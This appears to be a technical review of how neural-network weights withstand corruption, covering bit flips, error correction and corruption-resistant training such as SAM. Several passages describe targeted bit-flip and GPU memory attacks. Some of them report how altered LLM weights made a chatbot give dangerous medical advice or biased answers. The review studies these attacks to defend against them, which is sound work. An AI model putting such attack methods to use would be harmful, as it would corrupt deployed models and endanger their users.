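Noise in an analogue chip has a similar effect to rounding error. If each weight shifts independently with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average rise in loss is ½σ² tr(H). Rounding with step δ gives the same average when σ is about 0.29δ.

Unlike rounding error, Gaussian noise has no strict limit. Among ten million weights, the largest shift is typically about 5σ, so an L∞ budget must be about that large to cover every shift. The worst case within that budget moves every weight by 5σ in its harmful direction, which independent noise will practically never do.

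Slow drift is less random. If every stored weight fades by the same fraction c, the corruption is −cw, which is the same on every chip. Its slope term, −c(w·g), does not cancel when we average over many chips, so a test with independent noise could underestimate or overestimate the effect. We can test the drift directly by shrinking the weights and measuring the loss.

### One flipped bit in a floating-point number

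A bit flip usually changes a single weight, so n = 1, and the L2 and L∞ sizes of the corruption are both equal to the change in that weight. The size of the change depends on which bit flips. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the mantissa m, which holds the digits. The weight's value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2²³)

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, give the example of a weight of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. The table compares this with other flips in the same number.

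| Bit flipped | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.156250015 | 0.000000015 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.21875 | 0.0625 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | Almost zero | 0.156 |
| Sign bit | −0.15625 | 0.3125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁷ | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |

Shorter number formats limit how far a bit flip can move a weight. In the 16-bit floating-point format that many graphics processors (GPUs) use, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.15625 into 10,240. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip moves the weight by at most 128 steps, half the format's range.

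*BitFlipScope* (2025), which presents a method for locating flipped bits in a language model, argues instead that quantisation amplifies faults, because each flip changes a weight more when there are fewer bits. This is true of a typical flip. In an 8-bit integer, the average flip moves the weight by about an eighth of its range. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, 23 of the bits belong to the mantissa, and flipping one of them changes the weight by at most half its own size. But the largest possible change is far smaller in the 8-bit format. Hong and colleagues found that lowering the precision of the weights in digit classifiers cut the share of weights that one flip could make seriously harmful from about 50% to between 1% and 2%.

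Quantised formats are also vulnerable because groups of weights often share a stored scale. One flipped bit in the scale changes the whole group, so n can be large. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) studies a format that generates part of its weights from a stored seed. Its tests flip one bit in a weight, a scale or a seed, then count the changed weights and compare the L2 norm of the change with the L2 norm of all the weights.

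### Random and chosen flips

Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers and called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than 10% of the network's original accuracy. They estimated that 40–50% of the weights were vulnerable in almost every network. Every network also had at least one weight where a single flip removed more than 90% of the accuracy.

"Terminal Brain Damage" flipped every bit of every weight in eight small digit classifiers. A full test of the much larger VGG16 would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet networks it sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the highest exponent bit.

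In the five models where both flip directions were compared, only bit flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm, because these can make a weight enormous. Negative weights were mostly safe because a ReLU turns a huge negative signal into zero. Replacing ReLU in a digit classifier with a variant that lets negative signals through raised the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 99%.

A random bit flip is unlikely to do serious harm even in a vulnerable weight, because it has to hit the right bit. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues put the chance of serious harm from a random flip at about 1.3%, counting only harm from flips of the highest exponent bit. At that rate, 100 independent flips would include at least one harmful one about 73% of the time. An average over random flips is misleading because it combines many harmless results with a few severe failures.

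8-bit integer weights have no exponent bits, so random flips do much less damage to them than to floating-point weights. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) reports that 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with 93 million stored bits by less than 1%, but 13 chosen flips cut it from 69.8% to 0.1%.

### Sign flips

Flipping a sign bit turns a weight w into −w, a change of −2w. Hong and colleagues concluded that this could not do severe damage, because typical weights lie between −1 and 1 and so move by at most 2. However, they did not flip sign bits in their ImageNet networks.

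Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that flipping the signs of two chosen weights removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Ten chosen flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 out of 48 ImageNet classifiers. In many of these networks, even 100,000 random sign flips caused no consistent loss of accuracy.

In language models too, chosen sign flips do far more damage than random ones. Galil and colleagues tested three models on 50 mathematics questions. Two chosen flips cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 78% to zero and made it repeat the same sentence over and over. After 27 random flips in the same part of the network, it still scored 70%. Nemotron Nano, which has 8 billion weights, scored 94% with no flips, 92% after 100 random flips and zero after 17 chosen ones.

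Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The two flips were in different experts. Galil and colleagues suggest that a corrupted expert disturbs the signals for the tokens it processes, and that attention then spreads the disturbance to later tokens, including tokens that did not pass through that expert.

Flips in the highest exponent bit were even more destructive. One chosen flip took each of the three models to zero, and in one test a single random flip of this kind cut Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. For these bits, random errors can do almost as much damage as chosen ones.

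### Measurements on graphics processors and language models

These experiments changed the bits in software. On real hardware, Lin and colleagues produced eight flips in the 48-gigabyte memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, with its error correction turned off. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight reduced the accuracy of each of five ImageNet classifiers by 56% to 80%. Such flips are therefore possible in practice, though eight is a small number for a memory of that size.

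In models that generate video, the exponent also matters most. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) reports tests that flipped two bits in a stored weight. Quality scores fell by 46.3% on average when the flips included the highest exponent bit, compared with at most 3.4% when they did not. The size of the change mattered more than where or when the fault occurred.

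In 8-bit language models, a bit flip can change a weight by only a limited amount, so the flip's location matters more. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traces severe failures to corrupted weights that receive unusually large inputs. A flip that changes a weight by 0.5 changes the weight's output by 5 if the input is 10, but by only 0.05 if the input is 0.1.

The defence proposed there spreads strong signals over many channels and adjusts the weights to compensate, so the intact network computes the same function. A signal of 10 spread evenly over 100 channels becomes a signal of 1 in each, and the same flip changes the output by only 0.5. In 1,000 trials with random flips, none of the protected models failed. Reproducing the damage from particular catastrophic one-bit faults took thousands of bit changes in the protected model. An attacker might still find a different way to damage it with fewer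 changes.

### What a small corruption budget misses

Sun and colleagues assume that any change within the budget is possible and that the slope at the trained weights shows which change is worst. Neither assumption holds for bit flips. A single flip can change a 32-bit weight to only 32 other values, and some of those lie far outside any budget for which the Taylor approximation holds. A network whose loss changes little in the worst case at ε = 0.001 may still fail when one weight changes by 10³⁷.

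The problem remains even if each change is limited relative to the weight's size, as in adaptive sharpness. Flipping a weight's sign changes the weight by 200%, whatever its size, while studies of adaptive sharpness usually consider changes of a few per cent.

The gradient can also point to the wrong weight. Consider two weights with the same curvature, 4. The first is 0.5 and has a gradient entry of 0.01, and the second is 0.02 and has an entry of −1. The one-step estimate ranks the second weight as a hundred times more dangerous. The approximate effect of a sign flip is

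−2wg + 2w²h

where g is the weight's gradient entry and h is its curvature. The loss rises by 1.99 for the first weight and by 0.04 for the second. Galil and colleagues use the curvature term to explain why large weights tend to be critical in a trained network, where the gradient is close to zero.

Gradients can still help find damaging flips when the calculation includes how far each flip would move its weight. On an 8-bit ResNet-50, a repeated gradient search removed 99.7% of the accuracy with five flips. Choosing weights by size alone took eight flips to do the same. A score that combined size with gradient information removed 99.4% with one flip. However, the largest gradient entry does not reliably identify the most dangerous weight.

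Because bit flips are discrete, researchers can find the worst single flip in a small network exactly, by trying them all. One of the digit classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested has 21,840 weights of 32 bits each, so there are 698,880 possible flips. A continuous budget allows infinitely many changes, so they can't all be tried. Trying every combination of flips also becomes impractical as the number of simultaneous flips grows, because the number of combinations quickly becomes too large.

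A measure based on average loss can also miss faults that alter only a few answers. Hong and colleagues found single flips that made a network misclassify one chosen image while removing less than 5% of its overall accuracy. Lyngaas (2026) reported similar concerns about chatbots in October 2026, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which covered research by the security company Eclypsium. According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, Eclypsium altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Nvidia replied that strong controls on memory access block this kind of attack. A test could detect such a change only if it included the affected questions.

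### Error correction and integrity checks

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, regardless of how much the error would harm the network. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of faults in language models, assumes that ECC handles memory errors and examines only errors in computation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) also examines single bit flips in stored weights, partly because some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full protection.

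GPUs with GDDR memory, the kind in most workstation cards, lose up to 10% of their speed and 6% of their memory capacity when ECC is on, according to *GPUBreach* (2026). Two cloud providers left ECC off by default on such GPUs.

Even with ECC on, some errors are not corrected. *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack on GDDR6 memory that produces up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. The researchers recorded 387 double-bit errors that ECC detected but could not repair, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. In two other cases, three bits were wrong and ECC changed them to the wrong value without reporting an error. The researchers found no flips in GDDR7 or in HBM, the memory used in many data-centre GPUs.

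Nvidia still recommends ECC, but not as a complete defence. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, relayed Nvidia's advice to combine ECC with memory isolation and to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. Nvidia also advises operators to review how they share GPUs between users.

An integrity check can catch errors that ECC misses. The operator computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, when the model is known to be intact, and later recomputes it from the weights in memory. Changing any bit, even the lowest mantissa bit, changes the hash. The check does not repair the weights, and a fault goes undetected until the next check. The original hash must be stored where an attacker cannot replace it. Requiring an exact match is unsuitable for analogue chips, where small changes to the weights are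 normal.

Hong and colleagues instead tried to limit the damage inside the network by capping each signal at 6, which reduced the share of vulnerable weights in an AlexNet classifier from 47% to 3%. The cap stops an enormous weight from producing an enormous signal, but it protects less against sign flips, which can do damage with signals of ordinary size.

Protecting only the most critical weights takes fewer resources than protecting them all. Galil and colleagues tested this selective protection against the repeated gradient search, which could make up to ten flips. The table shows the average percentage of accuracy lost.

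| Network | No weights protected | About 0.001% protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9 | 39.1 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3 | 40.5 | 0.2 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 44.3 |

With 1% of its weights protected, MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy under attack, although Galil and colleagues write that this protection nullified the attack on every model they tried. MobileNet-V2 is the smallest of the four networks, with about 3 million weights, so 1% is about 30,000. Protecting all of its weights would take fewer resources than protecting 1% of a large language model's.

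## How does corruption-resistant training work?

Corruption-resistant training steers a network towards weights that tolerate small changes, whereas error correction and integrity checks protect the weights it already has. At each update, the training program corrupts the weights, computes the gradient at the corrupted values and uses it to lower the corrupted network's loss.

### The min-max problem

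Ordinary training searches for the weights with the lowest loss. Corruption-resistant training searches for the weights whose loss stays lowest under the worst corruption in the budget:

min over w of [max over a in the budget of L(w + a)]

The inner maximum equals L(w) plus the worst-case loss change, so the objective penalises both high loss and fragility. In the earlier two-valley example, minimising it selects the gentle valley, where the worst loss is 0.35, over the steep one, where it is 0.90.

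The program corrupts the weights only while it computes each gradient, so the finished network contains no corruption. It adds the corruption a to the weights w, computes the gradient at w + a, removes a, and then uses that gradient to update w. It builds a new corruption for every update because the most harmful direction changes as the weights change.

Finding the inner maximum exactly at every update would take far too long, so all the practical methods approximate it. They also compute each corruption from the current batch of examples rather than the whole training set.

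### A loss with two parts

Sun and colleagues mix the loss at the current weights with the loss at the corrupted ones:

(1 − α)·L(w) + α·L(w + a)

Here a is the one-step corruption for the current batch, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the corrupted network counts. They used α = 0.5. In the two-valley example, this gives a value of 0.325 for the gentle valley and 0.55 for the steep one. With α below about 0.15, the steep valley would again have the lower value.

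For a small corruption, L(w + a) is roughly L(w) + a·g, where g is the gradient. Substituting this into the loss gives

(1 − α)·L(w) + α·[L(w) + a·g] = L(w) + α(a·g)

For the one-step corruption, a·g equals ε times the dual norm of the gradient. To first order, the method therefore adds a penalty on the size of the gradient:

- L(w) + αε‖g‖₂ for an L2 budget
- L(w) + αε‖g‖₁ for an L∞ budget

The L∞ version is the same kind of penalty that Alizadeh and colleagues used to prepare networks for rounding.

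### Computing the update with or without second derivatives

A program can minimise the penalty itself or the two-part loss from which it comes. Minimising the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient. For an L2 budget, the full update direction is

g + αε·Hg/‖g‖₂

and for an L∞ budget, sign(g) replaces g/‖g‖₂. The product Hg gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along g. Software can compute it without writing out the whole Hessian H, but it has to differentiate through the gradient calculation, which takes extra time and memory.

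The direct version treats a as fixed and adds (1 − α) times the gradient g at w to α times the gradient at w + a. For a small corruption, the gradient at w + a is about g + Ha, where H is the Hessian at w. Under an L2 budget, a = εg/‖g‖₂, so the sum is again about g + αε·Hg/‖g‖₂. The difference between the two gradients therefore provides the curvature information that the penalty version gets from second derivatives.

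The two versions differ once the budget is too large for the straight-line approximation. Sun and colleagues used the penalty only for sentence parsing, with αε = 0.01. For two image classifiers, a language model and a translator, they minimised the two-part loss directly because this further improved accuracy on some tasks. Their L2 budget for training on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, and a one-step corruption of that size cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 to 13.8%. The approximation is unlikely to describe the loss that far from the weights, so minimising the loss directly was probably a noticeably different problem from using the penalty.

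### One SAM update

The most widely used method of this kind is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed to improve performance on new data. It uses only the gradient at the corrupted weights. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the method of Sun and colleagues with α = 1 and an L2 budget. Papers on SAM usually write the budget as ρ, and Foret and colleagues found 0.05 a solid default. One update works as follows:

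1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights w.
2. Scale the gradient to length ε, which gives the corruption a = εg/‖g‖₂.
3. Add a to the weights and compute the gradient again, on the same batch.
4. Restore w and move it against the second gradient by the usual learning rate.

Consider a network with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(100x² + y²)

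The loss forms a long, narrow valley, curved 100 times as sharply along x as along y. At (0.1, 1), the loss is 1 and the gradient is (10, 1), with length 10.05. With ε = 0.05, the corruption is about (0.0498, 0.0050), almost entirely along x. It moves the weights to about (0.1498, 1.0050), where the loss is 1.63 and the gradient is (14.98, 1.005).

SAM applies the second gradient to the original weights. Compared with the first gradient, the component along the steep direction has grown by half, while the component along the gentle direction has hardly changed. With a learning rate of 0.005, ordinary training would move the weights to (0.05, 0.995), and SAM moves them to about (0.025, 0.995).

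### The term that SAM leaves out

SAM's second gradient only approximates the gradient, with respect to w, of the loss at the corrupted weights. The corruption depends on w, so changing w also changes the corruption's direction. An exact calculation would include this effect, but Foret and colleagues leave it out to save time.

Omitting the term has little effect far from a minimum. In the example, including it would change the gradient from (14.98, 1.005) to about (15.00, 1.003). But the term grows as the first gradient shrinks. At (0.001, 0.01), SAM's gradient is about (5.08, 0.015), while the exact one is about (7.50, −0.23). Their second entries have opposite signs, so an exact update would push y away from the minimum.

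The pattern was similar in an image classifier that Foret and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The updates with and without the missing term pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training, then diverged as the network neared convergence. The network trained without the term did better on new images, and Foret and colleagues could not explain why.

For most of training, a one-step search found corruptions almost as harmful as those from a search with several steps. Near convergence on CIFAR-10, a five-step search found corruptions that raised the highest error on each batch by about 3% more than a one-step search did. This fits the earlier finding that the one-step estimate is least reliable near a minimum. Yet the extra steps barely affected the finished classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that SAM's benefits do not depend on finding the worst corruption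 accurately.

### Averaging over several corruptions

The multi-step defence of Zhang and colleagues trains against a series of corruptions of increasing strength. For each batch, it runs K steps of the multi-step search, which produces the corruptions a₁ to a_K. The defence then minimises the average loss over all of them and the intact network:

[L(w) + L(w + a₁) + … + L(w + a_K)] / (K + 1)

Each step usually has size 1.5ε/K. With K = 2, the first corruption has size 0.75ε, and the second can reach the full budget of ε. All the training steps for a corruption use the same batch, unlike the steps used to test a finished network.

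Zhang and colleagues' intuition, which they did not prove, was that training against several strengths of corruption would generalise better than training against one. Averaging over these strengths also keeps the intact network in the objective, which SAM does not do.

With K = 1, the average is ½L(w) + ½L(w + a), which is the loss of Sun and colleagues with α = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used this setting for CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, so those experiments did not test the use of several corruptions. When they compared the defence with the earlier method, they set the earlier method's α to 1, following SAM. Their CIFAR-10 comparison used the same budget and starting time for both methods, so it effectively compares α = 0.5 with α = 1.

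The defence starts only after a period of ordinary training, because corrupting an untrained network can disrupt its learning. The German–English translator trained normally for the first 30 of its 70 epochs (passes through the training data), and the English–Vietnamese one for the first 35 of its 52. BERT needed no delay because it was pretrained. Sun and colleagues had also waited 30 epochs before corrupting their translator.

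A user can also restrict the corruption to one part of the network, such as the last decoder layer of a translation model. Training still updates all the weights, but it lowers the loss only for corruptions of the chosen part.

### Several groups in one year

Penalising sharp minima dates back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. In 2020, groups with different aims introduced methods that train on deliberately corrupted weights. Alizadeh and colleagues presented their gradient penalty for rounding in April, and Sun and colleagues followed in June with a method meant to make networks less vulnerable.

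Foret and colleagues released SAM in October, and Zheng, Zhang and Mao released adversarial model perturbation the same month. Both groups aimed to improve performance on new data. In December, Wu, Xia and Wang presented adversarial weight perturbation, which corrupts the weights of networks that are also being trained on adversarial inputs.

Foret and colleagues called the work of Sun and colleagues perhaps the closest to their own, but distinguished SAM by its starting point in generalisation. Adversarial model perturbation is even closer to SAM. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) report in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that it makes the same two approximations as SAM, taking the gradient's direction as the worst direction and ignoring how that direction changes with the weights. Zhang and colleagues classify adversarial model perturbation among the methods that search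 with projected gradient descent, which can take more than one step.

### Training with random noise

An older and simpler approach is to corrupt the weights with random noise. For each batch, the program adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. Over many updates, this lowers the average loss around the weights instead of the worst loss.

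By Theorem 1, random corruptions of L2 length ε raise the average loss above L(w) by only about ε² tr(H)/(2k), so the method has little effect in a large network unless the noise is large.

In the narrow valley, random noise would not change the average update, because moving x up by 0.05 raises its gradient entry by 5 and moving it down by the same amount lowers the entry by 5. Noise training can favour flatter regions only where the curvature varies, whereas SAM strengthens the pull along the steep direction even where the curvature is constant.

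Random noise is a natural choice for analogue chips, whose errors are also mostly random, but it seems less effective than gradient-based corruption at improving accuracy on new data. When Foret and colleagues replaced SAM's gradient-based corruption with random noise of a fixed L2 length in one image classifier, the results were worse.

### The cost in gradients

Computing gradients takes up most of the training time, so the number of gradients per update is a good guide to the total.

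| Method | Gradients per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| Random noise | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 1, plus a product with the Hessian |
| Two-part loss of Sun and colleagues | 2 |
| SAM | 2 |
| SAM with a K-step search | K + 1 |
| Multi-step defence with K corruptions | K + 1 |

SAM and the two-part loss take the same amount of computation, but SAM uses the first gradient only to build the corruption, while the two-part loss also includes it in the update. The multi-step defence likewise includes all K + 1 of its gradients in the update. It can add each one to a running total instead of storing them separately, so Zhang and colleagues estimate that it needs less than twice the memory of ordinary training.

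Starting corruption-resistant training partway through reduces the computation it needs. Training the German–English translator required one gradient per update for the first 30 epochs and three for the remaining 40. This took about 2.1 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with 3 times if the method had been used from the start. For the English–Vietnamese translator, the factor was about 1.7.

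Comparing methods over the same number of epochs favours those that use more computation per epoch. In their main image-classification tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Foret and colleagues therefore let ordinary training run for twice as many epochs as SAM and reported its best score.

### What does SAM minimise?

SAM was designed to reduce the worst-case loss change, but its approximations could have changed what it minimises. Wen and colleagues compared three losses near the bottom of a valley, where the slope vanishes and minima differ only in curvature, and found that each loss favours a different kind of minimum.

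| Loss | Where it measures the loss | What it favours among minima |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction | The worst point within distance ε | A small largest eigenvalue of the Hessian |
| Ascent-direction | A step of length ε along the gradient | A small smallest nonzero eigenvalue |
| Average-direction | Averaged over random steps of length ε | A small trace |

Near a minimum, a step along the gradient can be far from the worst step it is meant to approximate, because a tiny change in the weights can turn the gradient towards the direction in which the loss rises most slowly. A step of length ε in that direction raises the loss very little, even if the loss rises steeply in others. The exact gradient at (0.001, 0.01) pushed y away from zero because a larger y turns the gradient towards this gentler direction. Minimising the ascent-direction loss exactly would therefore partly defeat its purpose,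 which may explain why restoring the missing term did not help Foret and colleagues.

SAM leaves that term out and behaves differently. Wen and colleagues prove that when SAM computes every gradient on the full training set, it reduces the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and with it the worst-direction sharpness. Analysing each approximation alone gives the wrong answer about what SAM minimises, but their combined effect matches the original aim.

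In the narrow valley, with a learning rate of 0.005 and ε = 0.05, the weights never settle at the bottom. Wen and colleagues' theorem for such valleys predicts that y shrinks to zero while x eventually jumps back and forth between about 0.017 and −0.017. The gradient then points straight along x, the steepest direction, so SAM's one-step corruption points in the worst direction after all.

Suppose the valley continues along a third weight z, and its largest curvature λ changes with z. SAM computes the gradient at a distance of about ε up the steep wall, where the loss is roughly ½λε². If λ falls as z increases, the loss on the wall falls too, so each update increases z slightly. The size of this step is the learning rate times ½ε² times the size of the slope of λ along z. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't move z once it has reached the valley floor, because the loss there is the same for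 every z.

Foret and colleagues found that SAM reduced curvature in an image classifier without batch normalisation. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

### The effect of small batches

In practice, SAM computes each corruption from a small batch. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) therefore writes SAM's objective as an average over random batches, each with its own worst corruption, and says small batches are essential to the gain on new data. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) notes that practitioners prefer smaller batches.

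Large training runs can compute corruptions from small batches while still using a large batch for each weight update. Foret and colleagues split each batch among several processors. Each processor computed a corruption from its own share and used it to compute a SAM gradient. They then averaged these gradients to update the weights. With a batch of 4,096 ImageNet images split across 32 processor cores, each core computes its corruption from 128 images.

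Corrupting the weights separately for each example changes which directions SAM penalises. Suppose the loss of the narrow valley is the average of two examples' losses, 100x² and y². The first example's corruption moves only x and raises the x entry of its gradient from 20 to 30. The second's moves only y and raises the y entry from 2 to 2.1. The average of the two corrupted gradients is (15, 1.05).

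With both examples in one batch, it was (14.98, 1.005). Corrupting the weights separately for each example therefore makes the extra pull along y ten times as large, 0.05 instead of 0.005. Each direction now gets an extra pull in proportion to its own curvature, so SAM penalises curvature in every direction, not only the steepest.

Wen and colleagues prove that SAM with one example per batch reduces the trace of the Hessian, and so lowers average-direction sharpness, the quantity that random-noise training targets. At a minimum that fits an example exactly, that example's loss curves in only one direction. Near the minimum, the example's gradient points along this direction, which is therefore the worst direction for that example. The average of these curvatures over all examples equals the trace of the full loss's Hessian.

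They illustrated both results with a loss function of four weights. Its valley floor is flat in two directions, and the loss curves upward in the other two by amounts that vary along the floor. Full-batch SAM moved to the point where the larger of these two curvatures was smallest. SAM with one example at a time moved to the point where their sum was smallest. Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss minimised the smaller curvature.

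The proofs do not cover the usual batch sizes or training settings. When a batch contains more than one example but less than the full training set, the gradient may not line up with the direction of largest curvature, and Wen and colleagues leave that case open. They also assume a very small learning rate and a corruption budget much smaller than that rate. Foret and colleagues kept the budget at 0.05 on ImageNet while lowering the learning rate from 1.0 along a cosine curve, so by the end of training the budget was larger than the learning rate. The analysis also omits momentum, weight decay and normalisation layers. In practice, SAM probably reduces some mixture of the largest curvature and the total curvature, but no theorem yet gives the proportions.

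## Does corruption-resistant training make networks more accurate and harder to corrupt?

Corruption-resistant training improved accuracy on every task that Sun et al. and Zhang et al. tried, though usually by less than one point. It also made the networks harder to corrupt, but one image classifier lost most of that protection when tested with a more thorough search for harmful corruptions. Some networks gained either accuracy or resistance without the other.

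### Accuracy and resistance on five tasks

Sun and colleagues compared ordinary training with their method on five tasks. They applied one-step corruptions that could change any weight in the trained networks. The table shows results for one L2 budget per task. Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, was used because the full dataset was too large for this experiment.

| Task and score | Ordinary | Resistant | L2 budget | Ordinary, corrupted | Resistant, corrupted |
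|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy | 66.56 | 67.06 | 0.2 | 41.79 | 52.51 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.26 | 96.12 | 0.2 | 71.44 | 87.92 |
| Language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) | 70.09 | 68.28 | 18 | 452.03 | 70.61 |
| Parsing, attachment score | 87.26 | 87.89 | 0.05 | 72.32 | 82.06 |
| German–English, BLEU | 35.33 | 35.69 | 1 | 11.17 | 31.25 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 removes about a third of the classifier's errors. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain removes only about 1.5% of them.

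The language model looks almost immune to corruption in a test that was mild compared with its training. Its training corruptions moved each weight by 0.1, an L2 length of about 480 across 23 million weights, while the largest test corruption had a length of 18. The CIFAR-10 classifier faced a harder test. At its training budget of 0.5, it scored only 21.42%, against 13.77% for the ordinary classifier. Its score may be low because each training corruption follows the gradient of a single batch, which can point in a very different direction from the gradient of the whole training set.

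These tests also use absolute budgets, so they cannot rule out that the resistant networks simply grew larger weights.

The accuracy gains also call for some caution. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the size of the training corruption up to a point and then falls, and they used a different size for each task. For CIFAR-10, they describe only a training set and a test set. If they chose the size using the test images, the reported gain is somewhat too high. They also trained both networks with otherwise identical settings, so the corruption-resistant network usually received about twice as much computation.

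### Repeated runs and significance tests

Zhang and colleagues compared their multi-step defence with ordinary training and two earlier methods. One was the method of Sun and colleagues, set to minimise only the corrupted loss, as SAM does. The other was adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains on adversarial inputs. They trained each network three times, and the table gives the mean score and the standard deviation, which shows how much scores vary by chance.

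| Training | CIFAR-10 | VOC | English–Vietnamese | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.46 ± 0.16 | 74.90 ± 0.20 | 30.64 ± 0.02 | 35.32 ± 0.13 |
| Sun and colleagues | 96.23 ± 0.03 | 75.13 ± 0.31 | 30.71 ± 0.05 | 35.53 ± 0.15 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 96.08 ± 0.09 | 75.03 ± 0.15 | 30.62 ± 0.17 | 35.49 ± 0.23 |
| Multi-step defence | 96.34 ± 0.08 | 75.77 ± 0.15 | 31.09 ± 0.10 | 35.88 ± 0.05 |

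Zhang and colleagues tested the differences with a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error. With three runs per method, they counted a value above 2.132 as significant. The multi-step defence beat ordinary training on all four tasks, but the researchers conclude that the two earlier methods did so significantly only on CIFAR-10.

One of these comparisons is borderline by their own figures. On English–Vietnamese, Sun and colleagues' method has a t-value of 2.20, just above the cutoff, but the gain is only 0.07 BLEU, which hardly matters in practice. The published table also lists a t-value of 3.06 for adversarial weight perturbation on VOC, but the means and standard deviations above give 0.9.

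The cutoff of 2.132 is for a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test has a cutoff of 2.776. At that cutoff, the multi-step defence still significantly outperforms ordinary training on all four tasks, but its lead of 0.11 points (11 of the 10,000 test images) over the method of Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 is no longer significant.

In a fifth experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. The defence raised accuracy from 92.03% to 92.78%, a gain of six or seven sentences out of 873. It would also fail the two-sided test. With both earlier methods, the training loss diverged in every setting they tried.

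It is also unclear how much the extra corruptions in the multi-step defence contribute. On German–English, training with two corruptions per batch scored 35.88 and training with one scored 35.69. But Zhang and colleagues also report 35.83 for what appears to be the same one-corruption setting. That 0.14 difference is nearly as large as the apparent gain of 0.19 from the second corruption.

### Resistance to rounding and random noise

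The multi-step defence also helped against corruptions that were not designed to be harmful. The table shows scores after rounding the weights or adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, with the points lost relative to the intact network in brackets.

| Task and corruption | Ordinary | Resistant |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 84.0 (10.5) | 92.2 (4.1) |
| VOC, 5 bits | 55.5 (19.4) | 65.8 (10.0) |
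| English–Vietnamese, 5 bits | 28.62 (2.02) | 29.56 (1.53) |
| German–English, 6 bits | 34.12 (1.20) | 35.13 (0.75) |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.005 | 92.5 (2.0) | 94.6 (1.7) |
| VOC, σ = 0.002 | 9.9 (65.0) | 74.9 (0.9) |
| English–Vietnamese, σ = 0.02 | 24.85 (5.79) | 27.21 (3.88) |
| German–English, σ = 0.02 | 32.09 (3.23) | 33.97 (1.91) |

The resistant networks lost fewer points in every row, so higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain their higher scores. The benefit varies widely. The ordinary VOC object detector failed almost completely while the resistant one lost almost nothing, but the resistant CIFAR-10 classifier lost only 0.3 points less than the ordinary one under noise.

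The earlier methods were less reliable against rounding. The method of Sun and colleagues scored 54.5 on VOC with 5-bit weights, one point below ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 4-bit weights, it scored 89.5, well above ordinary training but below the multi-step defence.

### Testing a defence with a stronger search

A defence against worst-case corruption needs to be tested against the most damaging corruptions that can be found. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier on one-step corruptions with an L2 budget of 0.1, then tested it with both one-step and multi-step corruptions.

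| Corruption | L2 budget | Ordinary | Resistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5 | 96.3 | 1.8 |
| One step | 0.1 | 82.8 | 94.5 | 11.7 |
| One step | 0.2 | 49.7 | 88.2 | 38.5 |
| Several steps | 0.02 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 2.0 |
| Several steps | 0.05 | 89.8 | 95.1 | 5.3 |
| Several steps | 0.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

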